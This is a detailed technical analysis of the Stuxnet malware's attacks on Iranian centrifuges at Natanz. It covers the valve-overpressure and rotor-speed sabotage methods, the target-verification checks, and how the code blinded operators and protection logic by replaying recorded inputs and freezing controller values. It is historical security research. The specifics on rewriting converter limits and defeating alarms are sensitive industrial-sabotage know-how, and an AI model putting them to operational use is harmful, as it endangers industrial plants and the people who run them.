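McDonald and colleagues write that the attack was meant to reach five times the normal pressure, at which the plant could suffer serious damage and the UF6 could solidify. Langner thinks the designers took great care to avoid solidification, because it would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once and Iranian engineers could easily have found the cause. He argues that designers who wanted that result only had to let the pressure keep rising. He believes they meant to strain the rotors so that the rotors would break early, though not necessarily during the attack.

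The code uses the fivefold figure only as a condition for ending the wait. It could have been a sign of success if the designer wanted the gas to solidify, or a safety limit if the designer feared that it would.

The code's limit of five times normal pressure would have been a poor safety limit. The Institute estimated that the normal pressure at the rotor wall was 20 to 30 torr (27 to 40 millibar) and that UF6 solidifies at about 130 torr at 27°C. Five times normal is 100 to 150 torr, which is around that threshold. At Langner's threshold of 100 millibar (75 torr), the gas would start to solidify at only 2.5 to 3.75 times normal. A warmer rotor would give more room, since the threshold roughly triples between 20 and 37°C, but nobody has published the wall temperature of an IR-1 under attack. The code also measures the pressure near the feed. If the Institute is right that pressure rises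 faster in the other stages, some centrifuges there would already be above five times normal when the reading near the feed reached the limit.

Langner's milder mechanism also has a problem, because even five times the normal amount of gas would add little to the tension in the rotor wall. An attack that kept the gas safely below the pressure at which it solidifies might therefore have broken very few machines.

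Langner's argument that the attack was restrained is stronger where it rests on the structure of the code. The code limits the wait to about two hours and then, if the auxiliary valves are relief valves, empties the cascade. It returns to state 0 and prepares to attack again weeks later, which would be pointless if the first attack had wrecked everything. Langner also cites the code's close monitoring of the centrifuges, "most likely" through their vibration sensors. The use of vibration sensors is doubtful, because McDonald and colleagues list valves, pressure sensors and flow meters among the code's targets, but no vibration sensors. In 2017 Langner dropped his earlier qualification and wrote that destroying the centrifuges was not the aim.

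The evidence fits an aim between these two positions, which was to break some centrifuges in each attack but leave the cascade able to run again. The Institute similarly suggested that the designers may have wanted to keep breaking a limited number of centrifuges in sets of six cascades. If only the 30 vulnerable centrifuges in each cascade failed, each attack would break up to 180. This would be a heavy loss, but operators who often replaced broken centrifuges might still have blamed faulty machines.

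### A brittle attack

The attack depended on many details of one plant, and Langner thought it so over-engineered that a small oversight could have made it useless. The valve pattern was designed for cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The false calibration, if Langner is right about it, required a particular make of pressure controller at all 21 points. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner thinks the designers must have expected such changes.

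A crash of the controller's program would have been worse than a failed attack, because the operators would have noticed it at once. The designers therefore made the code abort readily. Langner found an unusual number of error checks, and an error that the code can't work around ends the attack. Falliere and colleagues found that a later copy of the code also resets if the controller takes more than seven seconds over one pass through its program, which normally takes a small fraction of a second.

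The code can handle small faults. If it fails to isolate one centrifuge, it tries the next one in the stage. But it cannot adapt to a cascade of a different shape, so a routine rebuilding of the plant could have ended the attack without anyone in Iran knowing about it.

### Sequence C

The 1.x versions of Stuxnet, which attacked rotor speed, still contained code for the valve attack, but it never ran. Falliere and colleagues called the two nearly identical rotor-speed routines sequences A and B, and called the disabled code, which was written for the S7-417 controller, sequence C. Sequence C lacked the function that should have built a block of data describing the target's valves and sensors. Without that block, Stuxnet never made the change to the controller's main program that would have started the attack.

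Although a block of the attack code was missing, Falliere and colleagues worked out much of the code's structure in 2011. They found the eight states, the six groups of 164 devices, the 15 stages and the 110 devices that the code would affect. They could not tell what the devices were or what the code would do to them, because that information belonged in the missing block. They described the attack as a wait of about 35 days followed by seven minutes of sabotage. Version 0.5 later showed that those seven minutes come at the end, after the pressure has been rising for up to two hours.

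They also thought that sequence C looked unfinished, since it contained test code and empty cases, but they allowed that an earlier version might have worked. The discovery of version 0.5, which contains the missing parts in working order, confirmed this. McDonald and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet's makers had probably abandoned the valve attack in favour of changing the rotor speed.

Leaving the old code in place was a mistake if Stuxnet's makers wanted to keep the operation secret. Langner calls that code by far the best evidence for identifying Stuxnet's target, and doubts that anyone would have recognised version 0.5 without the later versions to compare it with.

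## How did the later version change the rotor speeds?

The later version of Stuxnet sent new settings to the frequency converters, which control the speed of the centrifuge motors, and left the valves alone. It alternated between two attacks about a month apart. The speed-up commanded the rotors to spin a third faster than normal, and the slowdown commanded them to slow almost to a stop and then return to full speed. The code ran on the Siemens S7-315, the small controller that handled the 164 drives of one cascade.

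### The 53-day cycle

The code waits a long time before it attacks. Falliere and colleagues found that once a minute it counts the converters that have reported a normal frequency, which it takes to be between 807 and 1,210 Hz. It adds at most 60 reports a minute to a running total and attacks only after the total reaches a fixed threshold. Because 60 is little more than a third of the 164 drives, a cascade with many broken centrifuges could still add the maximum every minute.

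The total starts just over halfway to the threshold on a newly infected controller, and it restarts from zero after each attack. The first wait is therefore about 13 days and later ones are about 27. These are minimum times, because the total rises more slowly or stops rising if too few converters report a normal speed. Once the total reaches the threshold, the code waits another two hours and then sends its commands.

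| Earliest time after infection | What the code does | Frequency it commands |
|---|---|---|
| Days 0–13 | Counts normal reports, then waits two hours | None |
| Day 13 | Speed-up, for 15 minutes | 1,410 Hz |
| Days 13–40 | Counts again from zero, then waits two hours | None |
| Day 40 | Slowdown, for 50 minutes, then a return to full speed | 2 Hz, then 1,064 Hz |
| Days 40–66 | Counts again from zero, then waits two hours | None |
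| Day 66 | Speed-up again, and so on | 1,410 Hz |

A full cycle takes about 53 days. The commands for 1,410 Hz and 2 Hz are in force for 65 minutes of that, or less than 0.1%. For the rest of the cycle, the plant's own program runs the drives.

During an attack the code suspends the plant's program, probably so that the program can't send conflicting commands. If a message to the converters fails, the code retries up to two times. If the controller takes more than 13 seconds to run through its program once, the code treats this as an error and waits five hours before it starts counting again.

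### A limit that the controller could rewrite

A frequency converter has a maximum-frequency setting, which should keep the motor from running too fast whatever speed the controller requests. The converters at Natanz received the requested speed as a percentage of this maximum. If someone raised the maximum from 1,064 Hz to 1,410 Hz, a request for 100 percent would therefore mean 1,410 Hz instead of 1,064 Hz.

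Stuxnet changed the converters' maximum speed setting and then commanded 100 percent of it, in whichever direction the motor was already turning. It could do this because the converters accepted new settings over the same fieldbus that carried their speed commands. The maximum could protect the rotors against a mistaken speed command, but not against a controller that could also change the maximum. For the slowdown, Stuxnet set the maximum to 2 Hz, so the command for 100 percent became a command to slow almost to a standstill.

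Converters with this weakness were still common after Stuxnet. In *Protecting an Industrial AC Drive Application against Cyber Sabotage*, Pentzin (2013) compared newer drives from ABB, Rockwell and Siemens and found that, by default, anyone who could reach them over the network could change their whole configuration without a password. The drives could also have a separate safety function that limits speed, and a password could protect its settings.

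Stuxnet changed many settings besides the maximum frequency. Each attack sent more than 140 messages to converters made by the Finnish company Vacon, or nearly 60 to those made by Fararo Paya in Tehran, and many of the settings turned off warnings and responses to faults. Most published accounts describe only the Vacon commands. In December 2010, Albright and colleagues wrote that the commands for the Iranian converters had not yet been deciphered.

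The February 2011 final edition of the dossier by Falliere and colleagues lists the settings for both makes of converter. The frequencies for the Iranian converters appear to be in tenths of a hertz. If so, the speed-up sets the converters to about 1,400 Hz, and both attacks end with a return to 1,064 Hz, so the two sets of commands were probably meant to have the same effect.

The messages that end the speed-up on the Vacon converters contain no frequency. Falliere and colleagues write that normal operation then resumes, but they don't explain how the maximum frequency returns to its old value. If it stayed at 1,410 Hz, an ordinary percentage request from the plant's program would have kept the rotors running too fast. The plant's program may have rewritten the maximum when it resumed.

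### Attacking several cascades together

Each S7-315 kept its own count and could attack without any outside signal. But an infected Windows computer connected to several of these controllers made them attack together. It checked each controller regularly, and when it found that one had begun an attack, it set a flag in the others that made them skip the rest of their waiting time and attack immediately. A recently infected controller could therefore attack long before its own 13 days were up.

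Falliere and colleagues say the computer checked every five minutes, but Langner recorded traffic every five seconds in his laboratory. Even with five-minute checks, the 15-minute speed-ups would have overlapped. Langner thinks one computer probably monitored six cascades, so a single synchronised attack could have reached 984 centrifuges.

Synchronising the attacks made them easier to notice, since rotors might fail in six cascades within the same hour. Neither Falliere and colleagues nor Langner suggests why the designers wanted the attacks synchronised. Synchronising them may have helped by leaving operators fewer unaffected cascades to compare with the affected ones.

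### Did the rotors reach the commanded speeds?

Stuxnet's code shows only the frequencies it commanded the converters to produce, but later literature often treats these as speeds that the rotors reached. The survey *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) states that the malware raised the frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes and later dropped it rapidly to 2 Hz. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) similarly describes commands that spin the rotors to "destruction frequencies".

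A heavy rotor cannot change speed instantly. The converter raises or lowers its output frequency gradually, at a set ramp rate, and the motor has only a limited turning force with which to overcome the rotor's inertia. The slower of the two determines how fast the rotor speeds up. If that rate is r, in hertz per second, the rotor's speed after t seconds is

f = f₀ + rt

until it reaches the commanded speed. Here f₀ is the speed at the start.

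Albright and Stricker suggested in November 2010 that 15 minutes might be too short for the rotors to reach 1,410 Hz. A month later, Albright and colleagues calculated a ramp rate of 0.3525 Hz per second for the Vacon converters. At that rate, a rotor starting at 1,007 Hz would reach 1,324 Hz after 15 minutes and need about 19 minutes to reach 1,410 Hz. A rotor starting at 1,064 Hz would reach 1,381 Hz after 15 minutes and need about 16 minutes to reach 1,410 Hz. If the converter eases into and out of the ramp, the speeds after 15 minutes are slightly lower.

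These speeds would still have been dangerous. Because stress rises with the square of speed, they would bring the rotor to between 85 and 97 percent of its breaking stress. Albright and colleagues add that the rotor might break at its first bending resonance before reaching these speeds. This conflicts with Langner's view that the IR-1 already runs above at least one resonance, but a higher resonance could also break the rotor.

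The ramp rate is uncertain. The figure of 0.3525 is 1,410 divided by 4,000, the acceleration time in the dossier's list of settings. Acceleration time is normally how long a converter takes to go from zero to its maximum frequency. The list gives no unit, and Albright and colleagues evidently read the number as seconds. Many converters store such times in tenths of a second, which would make the ramp ten times as steep.

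The same question affects the slowdown. Albright and colleagues thought that the speed might fall by less than 200 Hz in 50 minutes, while Langner describes the centrifuges coming "basically to a stop". The list includes a deceleration time of 19,990. If this is the time from 1,064 Hz to zero, the choice of unit reproduces both positions:

| | If the times are in seconds | If they are in tenths of a second |
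|---|---|---|
| Ramp rate of the speed-up | 0.35 Hz per second | 3.5 Hz per second |
| Result of the speed-up | 1,324–1,381 Hz after 15 minutes | 1,410 Hz within two minutes |
| Ramp rate of the slowdown | 0.05 Hz per second | 0.5 Hz per second |
| Result of the slowdown from 1,064 Hz | About 904 Hz after 50 minutes | 2 Hz after about 33 minutes |

Tenths of a second fit the timing of the attack better. A designer who wanted the rotors to stop within 50 minutes might well choose a ramp of 33 minutes, but would be unlikely to choose one of five and a half hours. However, the designers may have wanted the speed-up to end just below the breaking speed, which would favour seconds. Falliere and colleagues warn that some descriptions in their list are wrong, because a converter can run custom software that uses the settings differently. The slowdown is especially hard to interpret because it also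 lowers the maximum to 2 Hz. If the converter calculated its ramp from that new maximum, the rate would be far lower than either figure in the table.

The rotor can follow a steep ramp only if the motor supplies energy fast enough. In a thin tube, nearly all the mass moves at the wall speed v, so the kinetic energy per kilogram is ½v². Going from 334 to 443 metres per second takes about 42,000 joules per kilogram, or 47 watts per kilogram over 15 minutes. To follow the steeper ramp, the motor would have to deliver about 430 watts per kilogram, plus enough to overcome drag. Langner says the motors could run at up to 100,000 revolutions a minute, well above the 84,600 that corresponds to 1,410 Hz, but he gives no figure for their power. If a motor was too weak to follow the converter, the rotor would have lagged behind and might never have reached 1,410 Hz. Langner expects the acceleration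 to have taken several of the 15 minutes.

During the slowdown, a rotor that stops within 50 minutes loses an average of 19 watts per kilogram, either to friction or to the converter, if the converter can brake the motor. Falliere and colleagues found that the Vacon commands can begin with an instruction to stop by coasting, in which case only friction slows the rotor. But the slowdown settings also include one labelled as a brake chopper, a circuit that lets a converter burn off the energy of a slowing motor. The designers may therefore have expected the converters to brake the motors, though this works only if the braking hardware is installed.

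The number of critical speeds a rotor crosses depends on how far it slows. If it nearly stops, it crosses all of them twice, once while slowing down and once while speeding back up. If it slows only to about 904 Hz, it may cross none, and the slowdown might do little harm. In that case, the return to 1,064 Hz might strain the rotors more, because Iran often ran them at only 1,007 Hz.

The missing data are the unit and shape of the ramp, the rotors' starting speed, the power of the motors and the drag on the rotors. None of these would be needed if there were a public record of actual rotor speeds during an attack, but there isn't one. The speed-up is less uncertain than the slowdown, because even the slow ramp takes the converters to at least 1,324 Hz. The published evidence for the slowdown is consistent with anything from a modest dip to a near-complete stop.

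### Simpler and louder than the valve attack

Langner judges the valve attack to be about ten times as complex as the attack on rotor speed. The valve attack had to isolate 110 particular centrifuges in each cascade and somehow keep the relief valves from opening. The later version sent the same kind of command to one kind of device and checked only that the drives were running normally. It didn't depend on how Iran had arranged the centrifuges into stages, and it acted on all 164 centrifuges in each cascade, while the valve attack put the greatest pressure on at most 54.

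The new attack was also easier to detect. A rotor turns about a thousand times a second, a frequency people can hear. If the noise in the hall followed the rotors' speed, its pitch would have risen by about a musical fourth as they went from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The attack also blocked the plant's program for up to an hour, which he calls crude because a control engineer would sooner or later notice. The valve attack had kept that program running on false readings.

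The later version left the Cascade Protection System working, so the plant could still isolate broken centrifuges and relieve excess pressure. Symantec's researchers told Albright and Stricker they had found no code that would have stopped the plant from dumping its gas. The protection system could have kept one crash from causing others, and emptying the cascade might have saved some rotors that were still spinning.

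Langner takes this as evidence that the designers didn't want catastrophic damage, because a small piece of the old valve code would have been enough to disable the protection. This argument is only moderately convincing, because the protection system ran on S7-417 controllers, and the later version's code for those controllers no longer worked. To disable the protection, the designers would have had to get working code onto a second type of controller and coordinate it with the first. They may have left the protection alone just to keep the attack simple.

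The alternation between speed-up and slowdown is better evidence of restraint. Albright and colleagues point out that the slowdown would be unnecessary if the speed-up a month earlier was supposed to destroy the centrifuges. Langner likewise concluded at the end of 2010 that the attack would proceed slowly and incrementally and was not meant as "one simultaneous big bang". The slowdown may also have been meant to break rotors that the speed-up had only weakened, since a damaged rotor is less likely to survive the critical speeds it passes through during the slowdown.

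### Why did the method change?

Nobody involved has publicly explained why Stuxnet's makers switched from attacking the valves to attacking the rotors. One possible reason, which Langner suggests, is that control of the operation passed from a small group of control-system specialists to a larger organisation in Maryland, where the US National Security Agency has its headquarters. His evidence is that the later versions spread with the help of previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates, tools he associates with such an organisation.

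The dates only partly fit this. According to Falliere and colleagues, the June 2009 build could already spread through local networks and USB sticks, but the stolen certificates and the best-known Windows exploit appeared only in 2010. The component that attacked the controllers hardly changed between the 2009 and 2010 versions, so the makers had settled on rotor speed before they added the malware's most conspicuous tools for spreading. A change of personnel could have happened before June 2009, but the tools added in 2010 are not evidence of one.

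Langner also proposes that the makers may have lost their direct access to the computers of authorised staff, or that outside contractors had set up the drive system. Either would explain why the later versions needed to spread by themselves. Only the second relates to the choice of target. In that case, the makers would have needed new ways to spread because they had already decided to attack the drives.

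Langner also suggests that the makers had become less worried about discovery and may even have seen some benefit in showing the world what a cyberweapon could do. He admits that nobody knows whether this was intentional. The code gives little support to the idea that they wanted publicity, since it still hid its changes to the controllers and turned off the converters' warnings, and neither was needed for that purpose. It seems more likely that they accepted a higher risk of discovery in exchange for something else.

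The attackers probably didn't switch to changing rotor speeds because of a new cascade layout, although the valve attack worked only on one layout. Langner writes that Iran kept its cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages until 2012, three years after the switch. A smaller change at the plant, such as different pressure controllers, could have defeated the valve attack, but there is no evidence of one.

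The valve attack may also have disappointed its makers. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded in 2013 that they probably wanted to destroy more centrifuges than the valve attack could. The Institute inferred this mainly because they replaced it, but the number of centrifuges each attack could affect also supports the conclusion. By the Institute's estimate, the valve attack could have destroyed at most 54 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, while a change of speed strained all of them. Langner allows that the valve attack may have achieved nothing, or may have destroyed centrifuges only by accident.

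The signs of restraint don't rule out a wish for more damage, since the makers could have wanted to break more centrifuges than before, but not all at once. The rotor-speed attack also had fewer ways to fail, because it didn't rely on dozens of valves and sensors behaving as expected. Greater reach and greater reliability are the best-supported reasons for the change, since both follow from the design of the two attacks and don't require guessing who was in charge.

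## How did the code check that it had reached Natanz?

Both versions of Stuxnet made two sets of checks before they attacked. The configuration checks tested whether the controller and the equipment around it were of the right kind. If they were, Stuxnet copied its attack code into the controller. For the behaviour checks, that code monitored the equipment, usually for weeks, and attacked only if the readings looked like those of a working enrichment plant.

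### The later version

The 1.x versions reached far more computers than version 0.5 could. Falliere and colleagues recorded infected machines in more than 155 countries. These are the checks that kept the rotor-speed attack from starting elsewhere:

| Check | What passed | What it excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A Windows computer with Siemens's Step 7 | Home and office computers |
| Controller | A Siemens S7-315-2 | Plants with other controllers |
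| Communications module | A CP 342-5, which links the controller to a fieldbus | Controllers without this kind of link |
| Frequency converters | At least 33 from Vacon, Fararo Paya or both | Small installations and other makes |
| Speed | Repeated reports of 807 to 1,210 Hz | Ordinary industrial motors |

The first four checks concern configuration. For the hardware checks, Stuxnet read the controller's stored description of its equipment, which lists a number for each fieldbus device's manufacturer and type. It counted the numbers for the two makes of converter and chose its set of commands according to which make was more common.

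The code required at least 33 converters, a low minimum for a cascade with 164 drives. Falliere and colleagues don't explain the number, but the code expects 31 converters on each fieldbus segment, so the minimum may have been set to require more than one full segment. The accepted speed range is also wide, from 24 percent below the IR-1's nominal 1,064 Hz to 14 percent above it, and easily includes the reduced speeds that Iran preferred.

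### A factory that fails

Suppose a packaging plant has 40 Vacon converters driving its conveyor belts, and an S7-315-2 controls them through two CP 342-5 modules. A contractor connects an infected laptop. The plant has the right software, controller, module and number of converters, so Stuxnet copies its code into the controller. But the belt motors run at 50 Hz, so the plant fails the speed check, the last of the five. The code never counts a normal report, its running total never reaches the threshold, and the attack never starts.

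The converters' units don't change this result. The code accepts speeds in hertz or tenths of a hertz, and treats any number above 1,210 as tenths. The converter for a motor at 50 Hz might report 50, 500 or, if it used hundredths, 5,000. The code would read these as 50, 500 and 500 Hz, all too low. If a motor ran at 100 Hz and its converter reported in hundredths, the code would read 10,000 as 1,000 Hz and accept it. Even then, the plant would have needed 33 converters of the right makes to pass the check.

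With 40 converters, the factory is not attacked, but its controller keeps the altered program. If it had 30, it would have failed the previous check and Stuxnet would not have altered the program at all.

The checks protected other plants well from the attack on rotor speed, but less well from the disabled valve-attack code. Falliere and colleagues found that the 1.x versions copied this code to S7-417 controllers without checking the hardware description for any particular equipment. The code could not run, but if a plant's own program happened to use a data block with the same number as one of Stuxnet's, Stuxnet would change three bytes in it and might disrupt the plant.

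### Reading the plant's own labels

Version 0.5 required an S7-417 controller and then examined the Step 7 project, which includes a list of labels for the valves and sensors that the controller operates. McDonald and colleagues give the example PV-A21-8-160, a valve for centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21.

The code checked each part of every label. The letters at the start had to stand for a known type of valve or sensor, which excluded most equipment in other industries. The module had to be one of A21 to A28, which excluded even an identical centrifuge plant that used other module names. The cascade had to be one of 18, and the position of the centrifuge had to exist in a cascade of 164 machines in 15 stages. For example, stage 3 has four centrifuges, so a label for a fifth one there would fail the check.

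The code accepted three ways of numbering the centrifuges: by stage and place within the stage, by a single running number, or by row and column in a grid of four by 43. The grid has 172 places, eight more than there are centrifuges. Langner's plan of a Natanz cascade shows the same grid, with eight empty stands.

The code also checked that each label fit the wiring. A valve that the controller operates had to be on an output, and a pressure sensor on an input. Each cascade needed valves for 163 or 164 centrifuges, at least two auxiliary valves and at least three stage pressure sensors, while flow sensors were optional. McDonald and colleagues write that the code counted the matching devices and went ahead once the count passed a threshold, so a few missing or misspelt labels would not have stopped it.

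Finally, the code rated each cascade by the devices it had found and their arrangement, and kept the six highest-rated cascades. Langner believes that one controller served only six cascades. If so, its labels would have covered few others, and the rating may have done little more than exclude cascades with incomplete labels.

### Waiting for steady running

Once inside the controller, the early version waited until the cascades met all of these conditions:

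| Condition | What it excluded |
|---|---|
| Every cascade has run for at least three days or is shut down | Cascades that have just started |
| One cascade has run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297 | A newly commissioned plant |
| No auxiliary valve has moved during 300 successive readings | Moments when the plant is adjusting its gas flow |
| Between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves have opened in the past two days | Plants with unusually little or unusually much valve activity |
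| Most pressures near the auxiliary valves are in the expected range | Empty or badly disturbed cascades |

As described, the 297-day condition is redundant. If six cascades have run for a combined total of more than 297 days, at least one must have run for more than 49 days and already met the 35-day condition. The combined total could make a difference only with nine or more cascades. The 297-day figure may be left over from a design that covered more cascades, or the published description of the rule may be slightly wrong.

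The condition on valve openings is also hard to interpret. If most of these valves relieved excess pressure, as Langner thinks, the code was checking for a plant that vented a few stages every couple of days, which would be normal at Natanz and unusual almost anywhere else. But some of the 21 valves were probably feed, product and tails valves, which have to be open for a cascade to run.

### What the checks were for

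Langner says Stuxnet's makers were concerned about collateral damage, and estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. We can't tell from the code whether they had it check its target to avoid collateral damage or to stay hidden. If all the motors at a cement works had failed at once, the works would have suffered a loss and called in investigators, who might have found Stuxnet.

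Version 0.5 had the strictest checks, probably because its valve attack could not work without them. Each label in a Step 7 project comes with the address through which the controller operates that device, so reading the labels both confirmed the target and gave the code its list of valves to close. The rotor-speed attack needed no such list because it sent the same settings to every converter. Sparing other plants is less likely to have been the main purpose of the checks, since the strictest ones would then be in the version that spread most widely, and version 0.5 spread only through Step 7 project files.

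The behaviour checks made damage more likely because, as Langner points out, both attacks affect empty centrifuges very differently from those containing gas. Blocking the outlets of an empty cascade would achieve nothing, and the pressure condition kept the attack from running on one. The later version checked only speed. According to Albright and colleagues, centrifuges usually keep spinning under vacuum when they have no UF6 to enrich, so this version could have attacked empty cascades. Their rotors would still have been under most of the same stress, which comes from the motion of their own metal.

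The later version synchronised its attacks, so it could skip the behaviour check on some controllers and attack cascades whose rotors had only just started.

Steady running also helped to hide the valve attack. If a valve had moved while the code was recording the readings it would later replay, operators would have seen the same movement repeat every 21 seconds.

### The cost of precision

Each check could also make the attack fail. Version 0.5 repeated its configuration checks whenever an engineer loaded a new program into the controller, so renaming the modules or changing the cascade layout would have ended the attack. The three numbering schemes suggest that the designers were unsure how Iranian engineers would label their equipment, or expected them to change the labels.

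The later version did not check labels, but it depended on which converters Iran bought. If Iran had switched to another make, Stuxnet would have found too few of the converters it searched for and would not have altered the controllers.

### From the code to Natanz

Analysts inferred the target from the code's checks. Until 2013 they had to do this without the module names, because the 1.x versions lacked the code that read the plant's labels.

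The frequency converters were the first good clue to Stuxnet's target. In November 2010, after a tip from a Dutch fieldbus expert, Symantec announced that the code looked for converters from one Finnish and one Iranian company that were running motors at very high speeds. Symantec argued that few industries run motors that fast. A conveyor belt in a packaging plant does not, for example, and the United States controlled exports of efficient converters above 600 Hz because of their use in uranium enrichment. Symantec also asked readers what other uses such speeds might have. Albright and Stricker replied within days that the converters alone did not prove Iranian centrifuges were the target, since converters of this type had many other uses. The case became much stronger in December, when Albright and colleagues matched two frequencies in the code to the IR-1's nominal speed and breaking speed.

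The target of the S7-417 code took longer to identify. Late in 2010, Langner thought it might control a whole cascade, but considered a different site in Iran's nuclear programme more likely. He connected the code with the centrifuges on 27 December, according to a chronology he posted in February 2011 (Langner, 2011). In his year-end summary, he called it "beyond reasonable doubt" that Stuxnet's makers wanted to delay Iran's enrichment programme by damaging centrifuges.

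Langner had better evidence a month later. His *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) starts from a 2006 television interview in which Gholam Reza Aqazadeh, then head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that IR-1 cascades had 15 stages. Scientists had used this and other details from Aqazadeh to calculate the ideal cascade, which has 24 centrifuges in the feed stage and fewer towards each end. A table in the S7-417 code divides 164 numbered devices into 15 groups whose sizes follow the same pattern, but the stages are numbered from the opposite end.

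Stuxnet's table is close to the ideal cascade but does not match it exactly. Its last tails stage has four centrifuges instead of six, and its feed stage is one place further from the tails end. Such small differences are unsurprising between a theoretical optimum and a real plant, and it is hard to think of another industry that would arrange 164 machines this way.

The shape of the cascade pointed to the IR-1, but any Iranian plant with IR-1s, including a secret one, might have used the same shape. The module names in version 0.5 narrowed the target to Natanz, because public descriptions of its main plant mention modules A24, A26 and A28.

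### The converters nobody could confirm

Outsiders could not check that Natanz had the converters Stuxnet required. Albright and colleagues tried in December 2010 and found no confirmation. Iran had declared much of its centrifuge equipment to the IAEA in the mid-2000s, but not the types of converter or where it had bought them. Officials close to the agency said it didn't know which converters the plant used. Iran had also never let inspectors see the control equipment in enough detail to identify the controllers. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's makers knew more about these parts of the plant than the IAEA's inspectors did.

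Iran had bought converters from several countries, including Germany and Turkey, and had changed suppliers several times. Albright and colleagues suggested that some cascades might therefore have had too few Vacon or Fararo Paya converters to set off the attack, which could be one reason module A24 showed no obvious widespread damage. In February 2011, Langner still didn't know whether the infected S7-315s at Natanz were connected to Vacon converters. The code shows what Stuxnet's makers expected to find there, but neither he nor the IAEA had an inventory to compare it with.

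## Why did operators and protection systems see nothing wrong?

A sensor turned the gas pressure into an electrical signal, which the PLC converted into a number and stored in an area of memory called the process image. The plant's program and the SCADA screens both read the number from there, so a false value could mislead both the program and the operators. The program compared the number with its limits and wrote commands to a second area of memory, from which the PLC sent them to the valves. Both versions of Stuxnet interfered with this process inside the PLC, but in different ways.

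### The early version: a recording in the controller

A PLC normally refreshes the process image automatically on each pass through its program. On the S7-417, engineers can switch this off and have the program do it instead. Langner's *417 attack code doing the man in the middle on the PLC* (2010) explains that Stuxnet used this option to put its own code between the plant's program and the equipment. Outside an attack, the code copied every input and output unchanged. This puzzled Langner at first, because the PLC would have done the same thing automatically (*Examining the man in the middle*, 2010). The extra copying slowed each pass, so Stuxnet also disabled the check that would have reported passes that took too long.

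Before an attack, the code copied all the inputs once a second for 21 seconds. During the attack, it wrote these 21 snapshots into the process image in order, in a repeating loop. An attack of about two and a quarter hours would have repeated the recording about 380 times. In Control Global's *How to Hijack a Controller*, Langner compares this to a film heist in which the thieves feed old footage to a surveillance camera.

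The plant's protection program kept running during the attack, but it also read the recorded values. Suppose the program closes a centrifuge's valves when vibration exceeds a limit. The recording dates from a period of steady running, so the program reads a vibration below the limit, follows its rule and does nothing. An alarm program that reads the same memory also raises no alarm. An operator might hear a strange noise and doubt the screen, but a program that compares a number with a limit has no second source of information. If the protection program issued a command for some other reason, Stuxnet kept it from reaching the valves. Langner calls this a combination of "denial-of-control and denial-of-view".

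The code copied all the inputs, whatever each one measured, so the recording probably included the vibration sensors, although McDonald and colleagues don't list them among the devices the code looked for. The recording could not include anything that bypassed the S7-417, which is why Langner thinks the separate pressure controllers needed false calibration.

The design of the screens made the recording harder to notice. In footage from 2010, the monitoring software shows one cascade at a time and gives the pressures as numbers, whereas Langner would expect Western software to graph them. A pattern that repeats every 21 seconds is much easier to see in a graph than in changing digits.

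But the recording could not respond to commands. Operators at Natanz could open or close some valves with a mouse click. During an attack the click would have had no effect, and the screen would probably have kept showing the valve in its old position. The deception therefore worked best when operators watched the screen without trying to change anything.

### The later version: a program that stopped

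In the rotor-speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the plant's program for as long as the attack lasted, rather than feeding it false inputs. Langner says false inputs, the method used on the S7-417, would not have worked on the smaller S7-315.

In normal operation, the converters reported their frequencies over the fieldbus, and the program stored them where SCADA software could read them. Once the program stopped, the stored frequencies no longer changed, so a screen displaying them would have kept showing, for example, 1,064 Hz while Stuxnet was commanding 1,410 Hz. A constant frequency looked right because the rotors were supposed to run at a constant speed, whereas a frozen pressure reading might have looked suspicious.

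Stuxnet also suspended a second routine, which the PLC ran every 100 milliseconds. Falliere and colleagues describe it as a watchdog, used for logic that has to react quickly to critical readings. During a 50-minute slowdown, the PLC would have skipped 30,000 runs of this routine. If Iran had put an emergency shutdown there, operators could not have used it to stop the centrifuges safely even if they had realised something was wrong. Falliere and colleagues present this as an assumption, because they had Stuxnet's code but not Iran's and could not tell what the routine at Natanz contained, if anything.

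The converters could still have raised an alarm. A converter monitors its own motor and can warn operators or stop the motor if it stalls, overheats or exceeds set limits. The settings that Falliere and colleagues list for the Vacon converters appear to switch off most of these responses, along with the outputs that signal problems to other equipment. Some of the settings' labels refer to the stop button and keypad control, so a technician at the converter might have been unable to take over by hand.

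| Link in the chain | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring device | Pressure sensors may have had false calibration | Converters measured correctly, but most of their warnings were off |
| Values in the PLC's memory | A 21-second recording | The last values from before the attack |
| Plant's program | Ran on false readings | Did not run |
| Plant's commands | Did not reach the valves | The program sent none |
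| Control-room screen | Normal, slightly varying pressures | Normal, constant speeds |

The later version left the Cascade Protection System working, so the system did detect the damage. It could not identify why so many centrifuges were failing.

### Did the later version replay anything?

Falliere and colleagues write that Stuxnet recorded the converters' frequencies before the attack and played them back to WinCC, the Siemens SCADA software, during the attack. But Langner writes that the S7-315 attack did not record and replay values. He says the belief that it did is the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

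The two statements concern different computers. Falliere and colleagues describe the Windows computer on which WinCC ran. Siemens software communicates with a PLC through a library, a file of ready-made functions, and Stuxnet replaced this library with its own. The replacement passed calls to 93 of the original's 109 functions straight through and intercepted calls to the other 16. When WinCC requested a frequency, the replacement could return an old one, regardless of what the PLC's memory contained. Langner describes the PLC itself, where Stuxnet did not record the inputs and the stored values froze. Both accounts can be true, and an operator would have seen a normal speed in either case.

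The evidence for the freeze is stronger than for the playback. The freeze follows from the suspension of the plant's program, which Falliere and colleagues also found. It would have worked with any SCADA software that read the PLC's memory. Falliere and colleagues describe the playback in only a few sentences and report no test of it. Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, lists the same 16 functions, but this confirms only that the library intercepted them.

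Comparing Stuxnet's versions gives the playback some further support. According to McDonald and colleagues, version 0.5 intercepted fewer functions than the 1.x versions. They list nine for version 0.5, and five of the seven that the 1.x versions added have names that refer to reading or writing values. Version 0.5 didn't need these, because it falsified the values inside the PLC. If Stuxnet's makers could not do the same on the smaller PLC, they had a reason to do it on the Windows computer instead.

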